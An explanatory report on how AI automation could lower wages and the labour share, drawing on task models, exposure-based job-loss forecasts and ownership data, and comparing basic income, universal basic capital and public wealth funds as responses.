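# Job Losses from AI, and Basic Income or Shared Ownership as Responses

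## How households get their income, and what AI could change

Most working-age households live on their pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the tasks that employers pay people to do, such as answering customers' questions and writing software, and they are improving quickly. If they come to do much of the work people are now paid for, people who own little will need another source of income. The two most debated responses are basic income and shared ownership. A basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone. Under shared ownership, ordinary people would own part of the companies and machines that do the work and live at least partly on the returns.

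Households get money from work, property, and the government. AI directly affects the first two. It may lower what employers will pay for some kinds of work and raise what the owners of computers, software and companies earn. Whether a family gains then depends on how much of each kind of income it had to begin with, and most families get a lot from work and very little from property.

*Displacement* is the loss of work, or of new openings, because machines now do tasks that employers used to pay people to do. A firm that dismisses twenty clerks causes displacement, and so does one that keeps its clerks but stops hiring, though the second kind is much harder to see. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of job loss. If AI can draft most of what a lawyer writes, the lawyer's job is highly exposed, but the law firm might employ fewer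 lawyers or take on more cases, depending on the tasks that remain and on demand for its services. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the *capital share* is the part that goes to owners as profits, interest and rent.

### How income divides between work and capital

The US labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), dates the decline to 2001, after decades in which the share mostly stayed between 60% and 65%. The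 decline started well before modern AI, so AI can't be the main cause of the fall so far, though it could well make the fall steeper.

The labour share can also fall without anyone losing a job. It equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labour costs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour costs per unit in the business sector rose 1.4% over the year to mid-2026, while the price of output rose 4.7%. The rest of the price, including profits, interest, depreciation and taxes on production, rose 8.8% per unit. The labour share therefore shrank by about 3% (1.014 divided by 1.047), or a little under two percentage points. Workers received a smaller share of what they produced even though hours worked rose 0.4%, so the labour share is a poor gauge of displacement.

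A second measure covers the whole economy. Wages and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The two numbers differ partly because the 49.6% leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, and includes the self-employed by assuming that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. This assumption could matter more as AI spreads. If a freelance illustrator's rates collapse because clients can generate pictures themselves, the Bureau's figure will still count the illustrator as earning an employee's hourly pay.

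Both numbers differ from the share of household income that comes from work, because households also receive pensions and benefits, and companies keep some of their profits instead of paying them out. Both also count a chief executive's bonus as labour income, along with a cleaner's wage. As a first approximation, about half of the income that the American economy generates is pay for work. A typical working family gets far more than half of its income from pay, because the other half of the economy's income goes mostly to a small group.

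### Who owns the capital

In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of American households held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40% held 11.6%, according to its companion series, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. The Federal Reserve estimates these shares by combining national balance sheets with a survey of families. Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema and favours shared ownership, gives 93% for the richest tenth in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, but the Federal Reserve's current figure is the better one to use. The richest thousandth of households held $13.3 trillion of these assets, up from $11.3 trillion a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top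 0.1%* (2026).

Households between the median and the top tenth owned 21.2% of these assets in 2002, nearly twice their share today. Pension entitlements, which the accounts list separately, are more evenly spread, so these figures somewhat understate ordinary workers' stake in the stock market. Still, Beren (2026) reported in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that only 19.0% of families owned stocks directly that year, and that the typical holding among them was $30,000. Total household wealth, including houses, is similarly concentrated, with the top 1% holding 32.5% and the bottom half 2.3%, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

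Income in the United States is spread more evenly than wealth, but it too is unequal by international standards. In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr said that the highest-earning fifth of households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the lowest fifth 3%, and that the country ranked as the sixth most unequal in the G20 group of large economies.

In Norway, by contrast, the public owns a large block of the country's capital. When oil companies found large reserves off the Norwegian coast in the 1960s, the government claimed them for the country. It now taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into a state investment fund, as Saffron Huang, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, recount in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. Norway has one of the lowest levels of inequality in the world. The fund doesn't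 fully explain this, since Norway also has an extensive welfare state, which the fund helps to pay for.

### Two households

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose AI cuts wages by 30% and doubles income from capital. A household that earns $60,000 in wages and $1,000 from capital would go from $61,000 to $44,000, a loss of $17,000, or 28%. At a 4% return, $1,000 a year corresponds to $25,000 of savings, which is close to what the typical direct shareholder holds.

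The median net worth of households in the top tenth rose 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). For example, a household with that net worth might hold $2.5 million of it in assets that pay 4% a year and also earn $200,000 in wages.

| | First household, before | First household, after | Top-tenth household, before | Top-tenth household, after |
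|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $42,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Capital income | $1,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $61,000 | $44,000 | $300,000 | $340,000 |

The richer household loses $60,000 in wages, as much as the first household's entire pay before the change, but its total income still rises 13%. It had about five times the first household's income before the change and has nearly eight times as much after it.

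With wages *W* and capital income *K*, a household's total income changes by *K* − 0.3*W*, so it gains only if its initial capital income was more than 30% of its wages. The family on $60,000 would need $18,000 a year in capital income to break even, which takes $450,000 of assets at a 4% return. Many well-paid households would lose income too. If the top-tenth household had most of its wealth in its home, and only $1 million in assets that pay an income, its total income would drop from $240,000 to $220,000.

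The same shock can be applied to the whole economy, with labour receiving 52.8% of total income and capital the remaining 47.2%. This split is crude, since the remainder includes depreciation and some taxes. If labour income falls by 30% and capital income doubles, total income rises by about 31%, while labour's share of it falls to 28%. The family on $60,000 is still more than a quarter poorer. There is more than enough income to make up that family's loss, but no ordinary market process would deliver it, which is why the debate over severe automation is largely about distribution.

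The example leaves out how the losses would be spread and how prices might change. A 30% fall in average wages might mean that everyone earns 30% less, or that three workers in ten lose their pay entirely and the others keep theirs. In the second case, a single-earner family whose earner lost their pay would have $2,000 a year before any benefits. But AI might also make many goods and services cheaper, so that $44,000 would buy more than it does today.

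The extra capital income might not reach every owner either. Barr argued at Yale in November that strong competition among AI developers could make the technology cheap and widely available. If a few developers dominated, he said, they could direct much of the return to their own managers and shareholders, and smaller businesses could struggle to get comparable tools (IANS, *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap*, 2026). Someone whose capital is a small accountancy practice could then see their income from both work and capital fall. Barr also said that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, made some more productive and increased demand in some sectors. The 30% fall is a scenario to prepare for and does not describe the labour market in 2026.

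### The main proposals and where they come from

Three policies recur in proposals for replacing lost wages.

A *basic income*, often called universal basic income or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every person, with no work requirement and no means test. It gives people money but no claim on the assets that produce it.

*Universal basic capital* (UBC) is a policy that gives every person their own capital assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Owners receive the returns, but the state may restrict when they can sell.

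A *public wealth fund*, or sovereign wealth fund, is a state-owned investment fund. It may pay its returns to residents in equal amounts, called a *citizens' dividend*, as Alaska's fund does, or spend them on public services, as Norway's does.

To replace the first household's missing $17,000 with a basic income, the state would have to pay each of the two adults $8,500 a year. Universal basic capital would instead require giving the family about $425,000 of assets that pay 4% a year. A public wealth fund would need the same amount for that family but would hold it collectively. A government can start paying a basic income next month if it can raise the taxes. Assets on the scale needed for the other two options would take decades to build up, or require a very large transfer from people who already own them.

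The definitions broadly follow *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, though Trammell and Ho also include full robotics. They rank the proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens. They worry about people who have few savings when AGI arrives and can no longer earn more, but they add that inequality could rise a great deal even if many well-paid jobs survived, because the capital share might grow so much.

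Huang and Manning make a different distinction, between redistribution, which taxes and transfers income after it arises, and *predistribution*, which spreads assets and earning power beforehand. They count education and grants of capital as predistribution, and give the example of the GI Bill, the 1944 law that provided American veterans with access to education, housing and business loans. They accept that a basic income would also be predistributive if it came early enough for people to invest it in skills and technology before the disruption, but they doubt that the political will for it would exist by then.

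Basic income and shared ownership are both much older ideas than AI. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the pamphleteer Thomas Paine proposed a tax on inheritances to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He argued that the earth had once belonged to everybody and that private landownership had deprived most people of their share, so they were owed the payments. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would shrink the share of income that goes to wages. He favoured a "property-owning democracy" in which most citizens would own enough capital to live on income from both work and property. The philosopher John Rawls later adopted the phrase and judged such a system more just than a welfare state that taxes and transfers income but leaves the ownership of wealth concentrated.

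## How automation lowers or raises the demand for workers

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries. Over that time, output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold, and wages have grown with it, according to the economist Anton Korinek (2024) in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. So automation does not necessarily cause a large fall in wages. Whether AI would cause one depends on how many tasks it takes over, how much cheaper it makes them, and whether enough work is left for people.

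### The task model

Economists usually analyse how automation affects the demand for workers with a task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) apply to American data in *Automation and New Tasks*. In the model, an economy's output comes from many tasks, such as ploughing, invoicing and diagnosing illnesses. Firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines become cheaper for a task, firms move it from labour to capital. This shift is called displacement, and by itself it lowers the demand for workers.

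But automation also makes products cheaper to produce. Customers buy more of them or spend the savings on other things, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. In their model, new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, while automation can raise or lower wages.

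The simplest version of the model comes from the economist Joseph Zeira, and Aghion, Jones and Jones build on it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task, however cheap it gets. If people do 60% of the tasks (weighted by spending), they receive 60% of all income. The labour share therefore equals the share of tasks that people do, and the average wage is

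*w* = *s* × *y*

where *s* is people's share of tasks and *y* is output per worker. If output per worker is $100,000 and people do 60% of the tasks, the average wage is $60,000. Suppose AI then takes over enough tasks to bring the share down to 50%. With no change in output, the wage drops to $50,000. For it to stay at $60,000, output per worker must reach $120,000, a rise of 20%. The same ten-point loss gets harder to make up as the share shrinks, and going from 20% to 10% would require output to double.

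A 20% gain in output is large for a technology that takes over a tenth of all tasks. If the stock of machines is fixed and nothing else improves, output grows by a factor of the cost ratio raised to the power 0.1, where the cost ratio is what people would have cost divided by what the machines cost. The exponent is 0.1 because a tenth of the tasks have become cheaper. Machines that do the work for a sixth of the cost raise output by about 20%, so wages stay the same. Machines that halve the cost raise output by only about 7%, and wages fall by about 11%. For a given number of automated tasks, the cheaper the machines are relative to people, the better off workers are.

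Reinstatement reduces the growth in output needed to offset displacement. If new tasks bring people's share back up from 50% to 55%, output needs to rise by only 9%. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

It is unclear whether AI would leave new tasks for people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a new job is mostly a new combination of old mental operations. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before AI existed. If machines can do these operations, they can also do most new jobs built out of them,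 and those jobs might never go to people.

### When automation adds jobs to a trade

The formula gives an average for the whole economy, and a single trade can do much better or worse. Employment in a trade equals the amount it sells multiplied by the hours each unit takes. Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs per page. If labour is the only cost, competition halves the price too, and the number of translators depends on how many more pages customers order. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price.

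Suppose software doubles the number of pages a translator can finish in an hour. If labour is the only cost and the savings go to customers, the price per page halves. The effect on employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly orders respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, customers order twice as many pages and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, they order four times as many and employment doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, they order only 41% more and employment falls by 29%. If labour makes up only half the cost of a page, the price falls by a quarter, and demand needs an elasticity of about 2.4 for employment to stay the same.

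Agriculture is the standard example of low elasticity of demand. People don't eat ten times as much when food gets ten times cheaper, and Aghion and colleagues note that farming's share of both output and employment has fallen towards zero. Even if demand for translation is elastic, translators gain from cheaper pages only as long as each page still takes some of their time. Once AI does the whole job, more orders will not bring them work.

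### Bottlenecks

Buyers probably don't spend a fixed fraction of their money on every task. Aghion and colleagues assume that tasks are complements, meaning that more of one task does little to make up for a lack of another. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs surgeons. When machines make some tasks very cheap, spending shifts towards the tasks that remain slow and expensive. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, called cost disease, in 1967. The remaining tasks limit total production, so the pay of the people who do them rises.

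Complementarity also limits how much any one breakthrough can achieve. Suppose a task takes up 10% of spending, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task replaces another, is one-half. An unlimited free supply of that task would raise total output by only 11%, because the other 90% would still cost as much as before. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back output. He notes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

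In a preliminary version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that capital's productivity at the task level has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. The main gain from automation has come from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. The historical data come from a period when each wave of machines left most decisions to people, so they are good evidence that bottlenecks matter while some remain, but much weaker evidence that AI will leave any.

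### Wages as automation nears completion

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do steadily more demanding tasks. Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks and their workers over the rest. As long as there is enough capital per worker, labour stays scarce and earns more than capital. If automation gets too far ahead of the supply of capital, the remaining tasks can't employ all the workers. Some then do work that machines also do, and the wage falls to what a firm would pay for a machine to do it.

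The table uses their production function, with an elasticity of substitution of one-half, and a starting point close to theirs. Output per worker starts at 100.

| Tasks automated | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5 | 100 | 67% | 67 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 132 | 18% | 24 |
| 90% | 16.2 | 400 | 17% | 67 |
| 90% | 162 | 1,600 | 67% | 1,067 |

If automation jumps from 60% to 90% of tasks before anyone has built more machines, output rises by a third and the wage falls by 64%. Capital per worker must grow 3.6 times to bring the wage back, and 36 times to restore the labour share as well. The 36-fold increase would make workers sixteen times richer than at the start, even though they do only a tenth of the tasks. This is why Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

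"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four versions of the race between automation and capital accumulation. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly alongside it, much as they did in the last century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In the fourth version, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again. With the parameter values used in the paper, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds in the collapse, from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units.

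The speed of automation matters as much as its final extent. With the same values, long-run wages grow fastest when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they stagnate at the machine's level if the pace stays above 18%. At 14%, wages grow by 8% a year and output by 18%, so pay keeps rising while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on an assumed productivity of capital that makes the whole economy grow at 18% a year.

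In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100%. Yet capital's share of income levels off at around one-third, because the few tasks left to humans are essential and expensive. This holds only if automation isn't too fast relative to investment. Otherwise capital's share approaches 100%, as they note in a footnote crediting Restrepo.

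Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals, wages eventually fall even at the slow historical pace of automation. When that resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. But if AI also automates research, technology improves faster and raises the productivity of both machines and workers, so wages can grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, and it isn't clear which would be larger.

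### Wages when AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy, logistics and science are plausible bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. Under these assumptions, machines do all the bottleneck work in the long run, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

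Wages in this economy stay above zero because computing power costs money and employing a worker saves some of it. But they can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. If it costs $3 to run an AI that does an hour of an accountant's work, no firm will pay an accountant more than $3 for that hour. The same limit applies to jobs that haven't been automated, because firms would automate them if wages rose any higher. Output grows with computing power while total wages stay bounded, so labour's share of income falls toward zero.

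Building enough computers to match the brains of everyone alive could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform 10^21. By those estimates, the computers could match the brains of between 1,000 and 100,000 people, and matching eight billion would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power. But a machine may need far less computation than a brain does. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation and a brain the equivalent of perhaps billions.

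The transition might be gradual or abrupt, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate a task only once they can spare the capacity, and workers shift to other tasks as their wages adjust smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate, a single discovery can eliminate demand for a skill. Workers with that skill keep a high wage premium until their last task is automated, then lose it suddenly.

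Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced everything as they used to and earned their old wages. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which can't happen in a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

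Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse that Korinek and Suh find, because his starting economy has only workers and no machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, today's wage is high because workers have a lot of capital to work with, and the collapse lowers it to exactly what it would be if no task had ever been automated. A zone without AI would need buildings, tools, land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In the simulation, the return that owners of capital can demand more than triples. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails when other finite resources limit output. He argues that the sum of wages and the returns to land and similar resources would still rise, but people who own none of those resources could still be worse off. His argument therefore guarantees workers what they could earn with almost no capital, but probably not today's wages.

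### Comparative advantage

People who expect human work to survive often appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Suppose a large computing cluster can use an hour either to earn $1,000 in drug discovery or to do 50 hours of human bookkeeping. Using it for bookkeeping would give up $20 for each hour of human work saved, so a firm does better to hire any bookkeeper who costs less than that, even if the AI is better at bookkeeping. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in which a superior intelligence might find it useful to trade with humans even though they are like ants to it.

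The argument is correct that people would have some paid work, but that work might not pay enough to live on. If owners build so many clusters that the best remaining use of an extra hour of cluster time is worth only $100, the most a firm will pay the bookkeeper drops to $2. Korinek makes the same point with horses, which still have a comparative advantage over engines but lost most of their economic value because engines made their terms of trade so much worse.

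Restrepo adds that Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee people a set of tasks of their own. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs determine the prices. If an AI economy left some bottleneck tasks to a fixed number of humans, it would soon need more of those tasks done than the humans could do, so machines would end up doing them as well.

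A wage ceiling of $2 an hour would matter less if AI also made almost everything cheap, but Korinek expects that housing, energy and food, which people can't do without, might become more expensive relative to wages. The horse analogy also leaves out that people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them.

### Work that people want other people to do

Customers may also want certain services from a human even when a machine does them better. According to Korinek, parents may want a real human connection for their children, football fans want to watch people, and many religions require a person to perform their rites. Laws also reserve some roles, such as judge or company officer, for humans. He expects some professionals to keep working for a time as a "human veneer", passing on an AI's diagnosis or advice to clients who don't yet trust the machine.

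Restrepo doubts that most of these preferences for human workers would last if AI were enough better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and matches the best therapists in the world, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. Few parents would refuse the best medical care for a sick child because a machine provided it. Korinek and Suh suggest that courts might face similar pressure to use AI judges if they proved fairer than human ones, and that a robot priest might eventually be hard to tell from a human one.

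These replies work much better for medicine than for football. Patients want to get well, so good enough automated care can outweigh their preference for a human doctor. Football fans pay to see people play, which no amount of computing power can supply, and the ceiling on wages in Restrepo's model doesn't apply to that work. Some human work would therefore probably last indefinitely, with pay that depends on how much people spend on it.

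Under the task formula, the labour share would be about 10% if people spent 10% of their income on services that only humans could provide and machines did everything else. Output per worker would then have to be six times as high as in the 60% case to keep the average wage the same. That might well happen with very capable AI, and richer people might spend more than 10% on such services. But pay could be very unequal, since a few performers can entertain millions. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, they find that a shrinking group might earn ever more while everyone else's wages fall to the cost of having machines do the same work.

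A government could also by law reserve more jobs for people than customers would choose. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a planner who wants to maximise wage growth lets automation run freely for about 14 years and then slows it down, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first but eventually gives up almost all of what it could have produced. Korinek prefers to let output grow and give a small part of the gain to the workers whose pay has fallen. That could leave everyone better off, though he expects the politics to be difficult.

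## How forecasts of job losses are made and what they predict

The task model explains why automation can raise or lower demand for workers, but forecasting job numbers requires an estimate for each part of the model. Most forecasters work in five steps. They rate what AI could do in each task, combine the ratings into an exposure score for each occupation, assume how widely employers will adopt AI, convert the hours saved into lost jobs, and subtract the new jobs. The fourth step gives the *gross* loss, and the fifth gives the *net* loss. Forecasters multiply their estimates of exposure, adoption and time saved, so if one forecaster's estimates are each twice another's, the resulting gross loss is eight times as large.

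### One occupation, step by step

Suppose customer service agents spend 40% of their time answering routine questions, 30% changing orders and account details, 20% on complaints and unusual cases, and 10% in training and meetings. A common scale rates a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. If routine questions are rated 1, order and account changes 0.5, and the rest 0, the occupation's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 55%.

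If employers use AI for 40% of that exposed work and it halves the time the work takes, they save 0.55 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 11%, of total hours, equal to 110,000 full-time jobs. This is a plausible size. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, reports that an AI assistant in one call centre raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15%, which means about 13% less time per issue.

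The 110,000 is a loss only if customers want no more service than before. If labour is the only cost and the savings go to customers, the result depends on the price elasticity of demand:

| Adoption | Hours saved | Change in jobs, demand fixed | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% | −55,000 | −28,000 | +29,000 |
| 40% | 11% | −110,000 | −57,000 | +60,000 |
| 80% | 22% | −220,000 | −117,000 | +132,000 |

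Adoption changes the size of the effect on jobs, and a large enough rise in demand can turn a loss into a gain. For customer service, the middle columns are more believable than the last, because people mostly call when something has gone wrong, and cheaper calls won't make that happen more often.

The last step is to count new jobs. If employers create one new job, such as testing the AI's replies, for every four they cut, the loss of 57,000 shrinks to about 42,000. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses that ratio as its middle assumption. The paper notes that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous over the next thirty years.

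These jobs could all be cut without layoffs. Korinek and colleagues put the normal quit rate in office and professional work at 0.63% a month, or more than 7% a year. At that rate, the call centres could cut 57,000 jobs within a year by not replacing people who leave, and the loss would fall on applicants who would otherwise have been hired.

Adding up tasks one at a time may also get the timing wrong. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that automation saves little labour until AI can do most of a connected sequence of tasks. For example, a call-centre agent who has to stay on the line for the last step of a call is still busy for the whole call. If he is right, job losses would start later than the standard method predicts, then happen faster.

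The exposure score also doesn't reflect which tasks AI takes over, so two occupations with the same score could have opposite changes in pay and employment. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, gives two examples in a Goldman Sachs podcast. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, and pay fell. Spell-checkers automated the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders with higher pay.

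### Estimates from 2013 to 2023

The most famous figure in this field, 47%, comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine job traits such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that about 47% of American workers were in occupations with a better than 70% chance of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. This is a gross estimate of what might become technically possible. It doesn't account for how quickly employers would adopt the technology, how customers would respond or what new jobs would appear, so the result depends almost entirely on judgments about what can be automated, particularly the 70 hand-made labels.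 Many people read it as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear, but American employment has grown since.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in 2016 with a study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They argued that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had rated bookkeeping clerks as almost certain to be automatable, but only about a quarter of those clerks did work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey of what individual workers did, and the share of jobs at high risk dropped to 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Their figure also leaves out new jobs and has no firm date. The whole difference between Frey and Osborne's 47% and this 9% comes from the second step, which turns ratings into scores for jobs.

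The scale in the call-centre example comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and a language model rate the tasks of every American occupation. They found that about 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. The ratings include no time frame and are based on what models could do in early 2023, so many of the zero ratings are probably out of date.

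Ratings of this kind have misled before. Economists once identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth, according to *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026) by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic.

### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory propose measuring what people already use AI for instead of what it could do. Their measure, *observed exposure*, starts from the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for AI. It counts a task only if Anthropic's usage data show enough people doing it at work with Claude, the company's AI model. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks where AI assists get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If the call-centre agents used AI only for routine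 questions, and only as an aid, their theoretical exposure would be 55% and their observed exposure 20%.

Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all prevent people from using a model for a task it could do. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills at a pharmacy as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found nobody using Claude for it.

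Observed exposure seems to pick up something that theoretical exposure misses. For every ten points of observed exposure, the US government's forecast of an occupation's growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower, while theoretical exposure alone shows no such relationship. But the link is slight, and the government's growth figures are themselves forecasts.

Observed exposure probably understates AI's reach, since it leaves out products that compete with Claude and counts tasks Claude is rarely used for as zero. When Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do unaided, their answers were generally above the observed score for their occupation and below the theoretical one. These users aren't typical workers, though, as around 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees.

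The measure also doesn't give an adoption rate, because it counts a task in full once usage passes a threshold, even if most people still do the task by hand. Korinek and colleagues therefore multiply the economy-wide average, 14%, by a separate adoption rate of 10%, and conclude that AI had a part in roughly 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Forecasters predict larger job losses if they expect the gap between AI's capabilities and its use to close quickly than if they attribute it to lasting obstacles. Thompson leans towards the second view. He argues that adoption will take much longer than the growth in capabilities, because AI needs access to the right information and must cost less than the worker, including what a firm spends to make it reliable.

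### What current forecasts predict

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, and that slower hiring could lower employment by a further 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The 9% is about 15 million people over ten years, and it is a gross figure, meaning it does not subtract new jobs. Briggs starts from a forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15% once employers have fully adopted it. He then applies a historical pattern in which each 1% of technology-driven productivity growth raises job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years, according to the Miami Herald.

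The result depends heavily on that conversion factor. In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong estimated displacement at 6–7%, with a range of 3–14%, using the same 15% productivity gain. The 9% estimate implies that each point of productivity displaces about 0.6% of workers, up from 0.4–0.5%. The factor is an average from technologies that each automated a fairly narrow set of tasks, and it may not hold for AI.

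Briggs expects new jobs to eventually absorb all the workers AI displaces. About 30 million jobs appear in the United States every year and 29 million disappear, so creating them 5% faster would make room for 1.5 million more people a year, or 15 million over the decade. He expects unemployment to rise by less than a percentage point in any one year if the losses are spread out, but they may be concentrated in recessions. Routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator have historically held steady as a share of employment in good times, then dropped in recessions without recovering. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

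Daron Acemoglu told the same Goldman podcast that he expected a net job loss of less than 2–4% within five years. His estimate depends mainly on adoption, and he thinks most large employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications outside software engineering. Over 10 to 15 years he expects larger net losses if companies keep investing in replacing workers. A breakthrough in robotics could also allow the automation of physical work, which is about half of all work.

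The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveys employers instead of using task ratings. More than 1,000 employers contributed to its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which forecasts that 92 million jobs will be displaced worldwide by 2030 and 170 million created, a net gain of 78 million. Those totals include the effects of other trends, such as ageing populations and the shift to clean energy. AI and information processing account for about 9 million of the lost jobs and 11 million of the new ones. In this method, the employers' own guesses replace all five steps. Employers may know their hiring plans for next year, but they have little special knowledge of which industries will exist in 2030.

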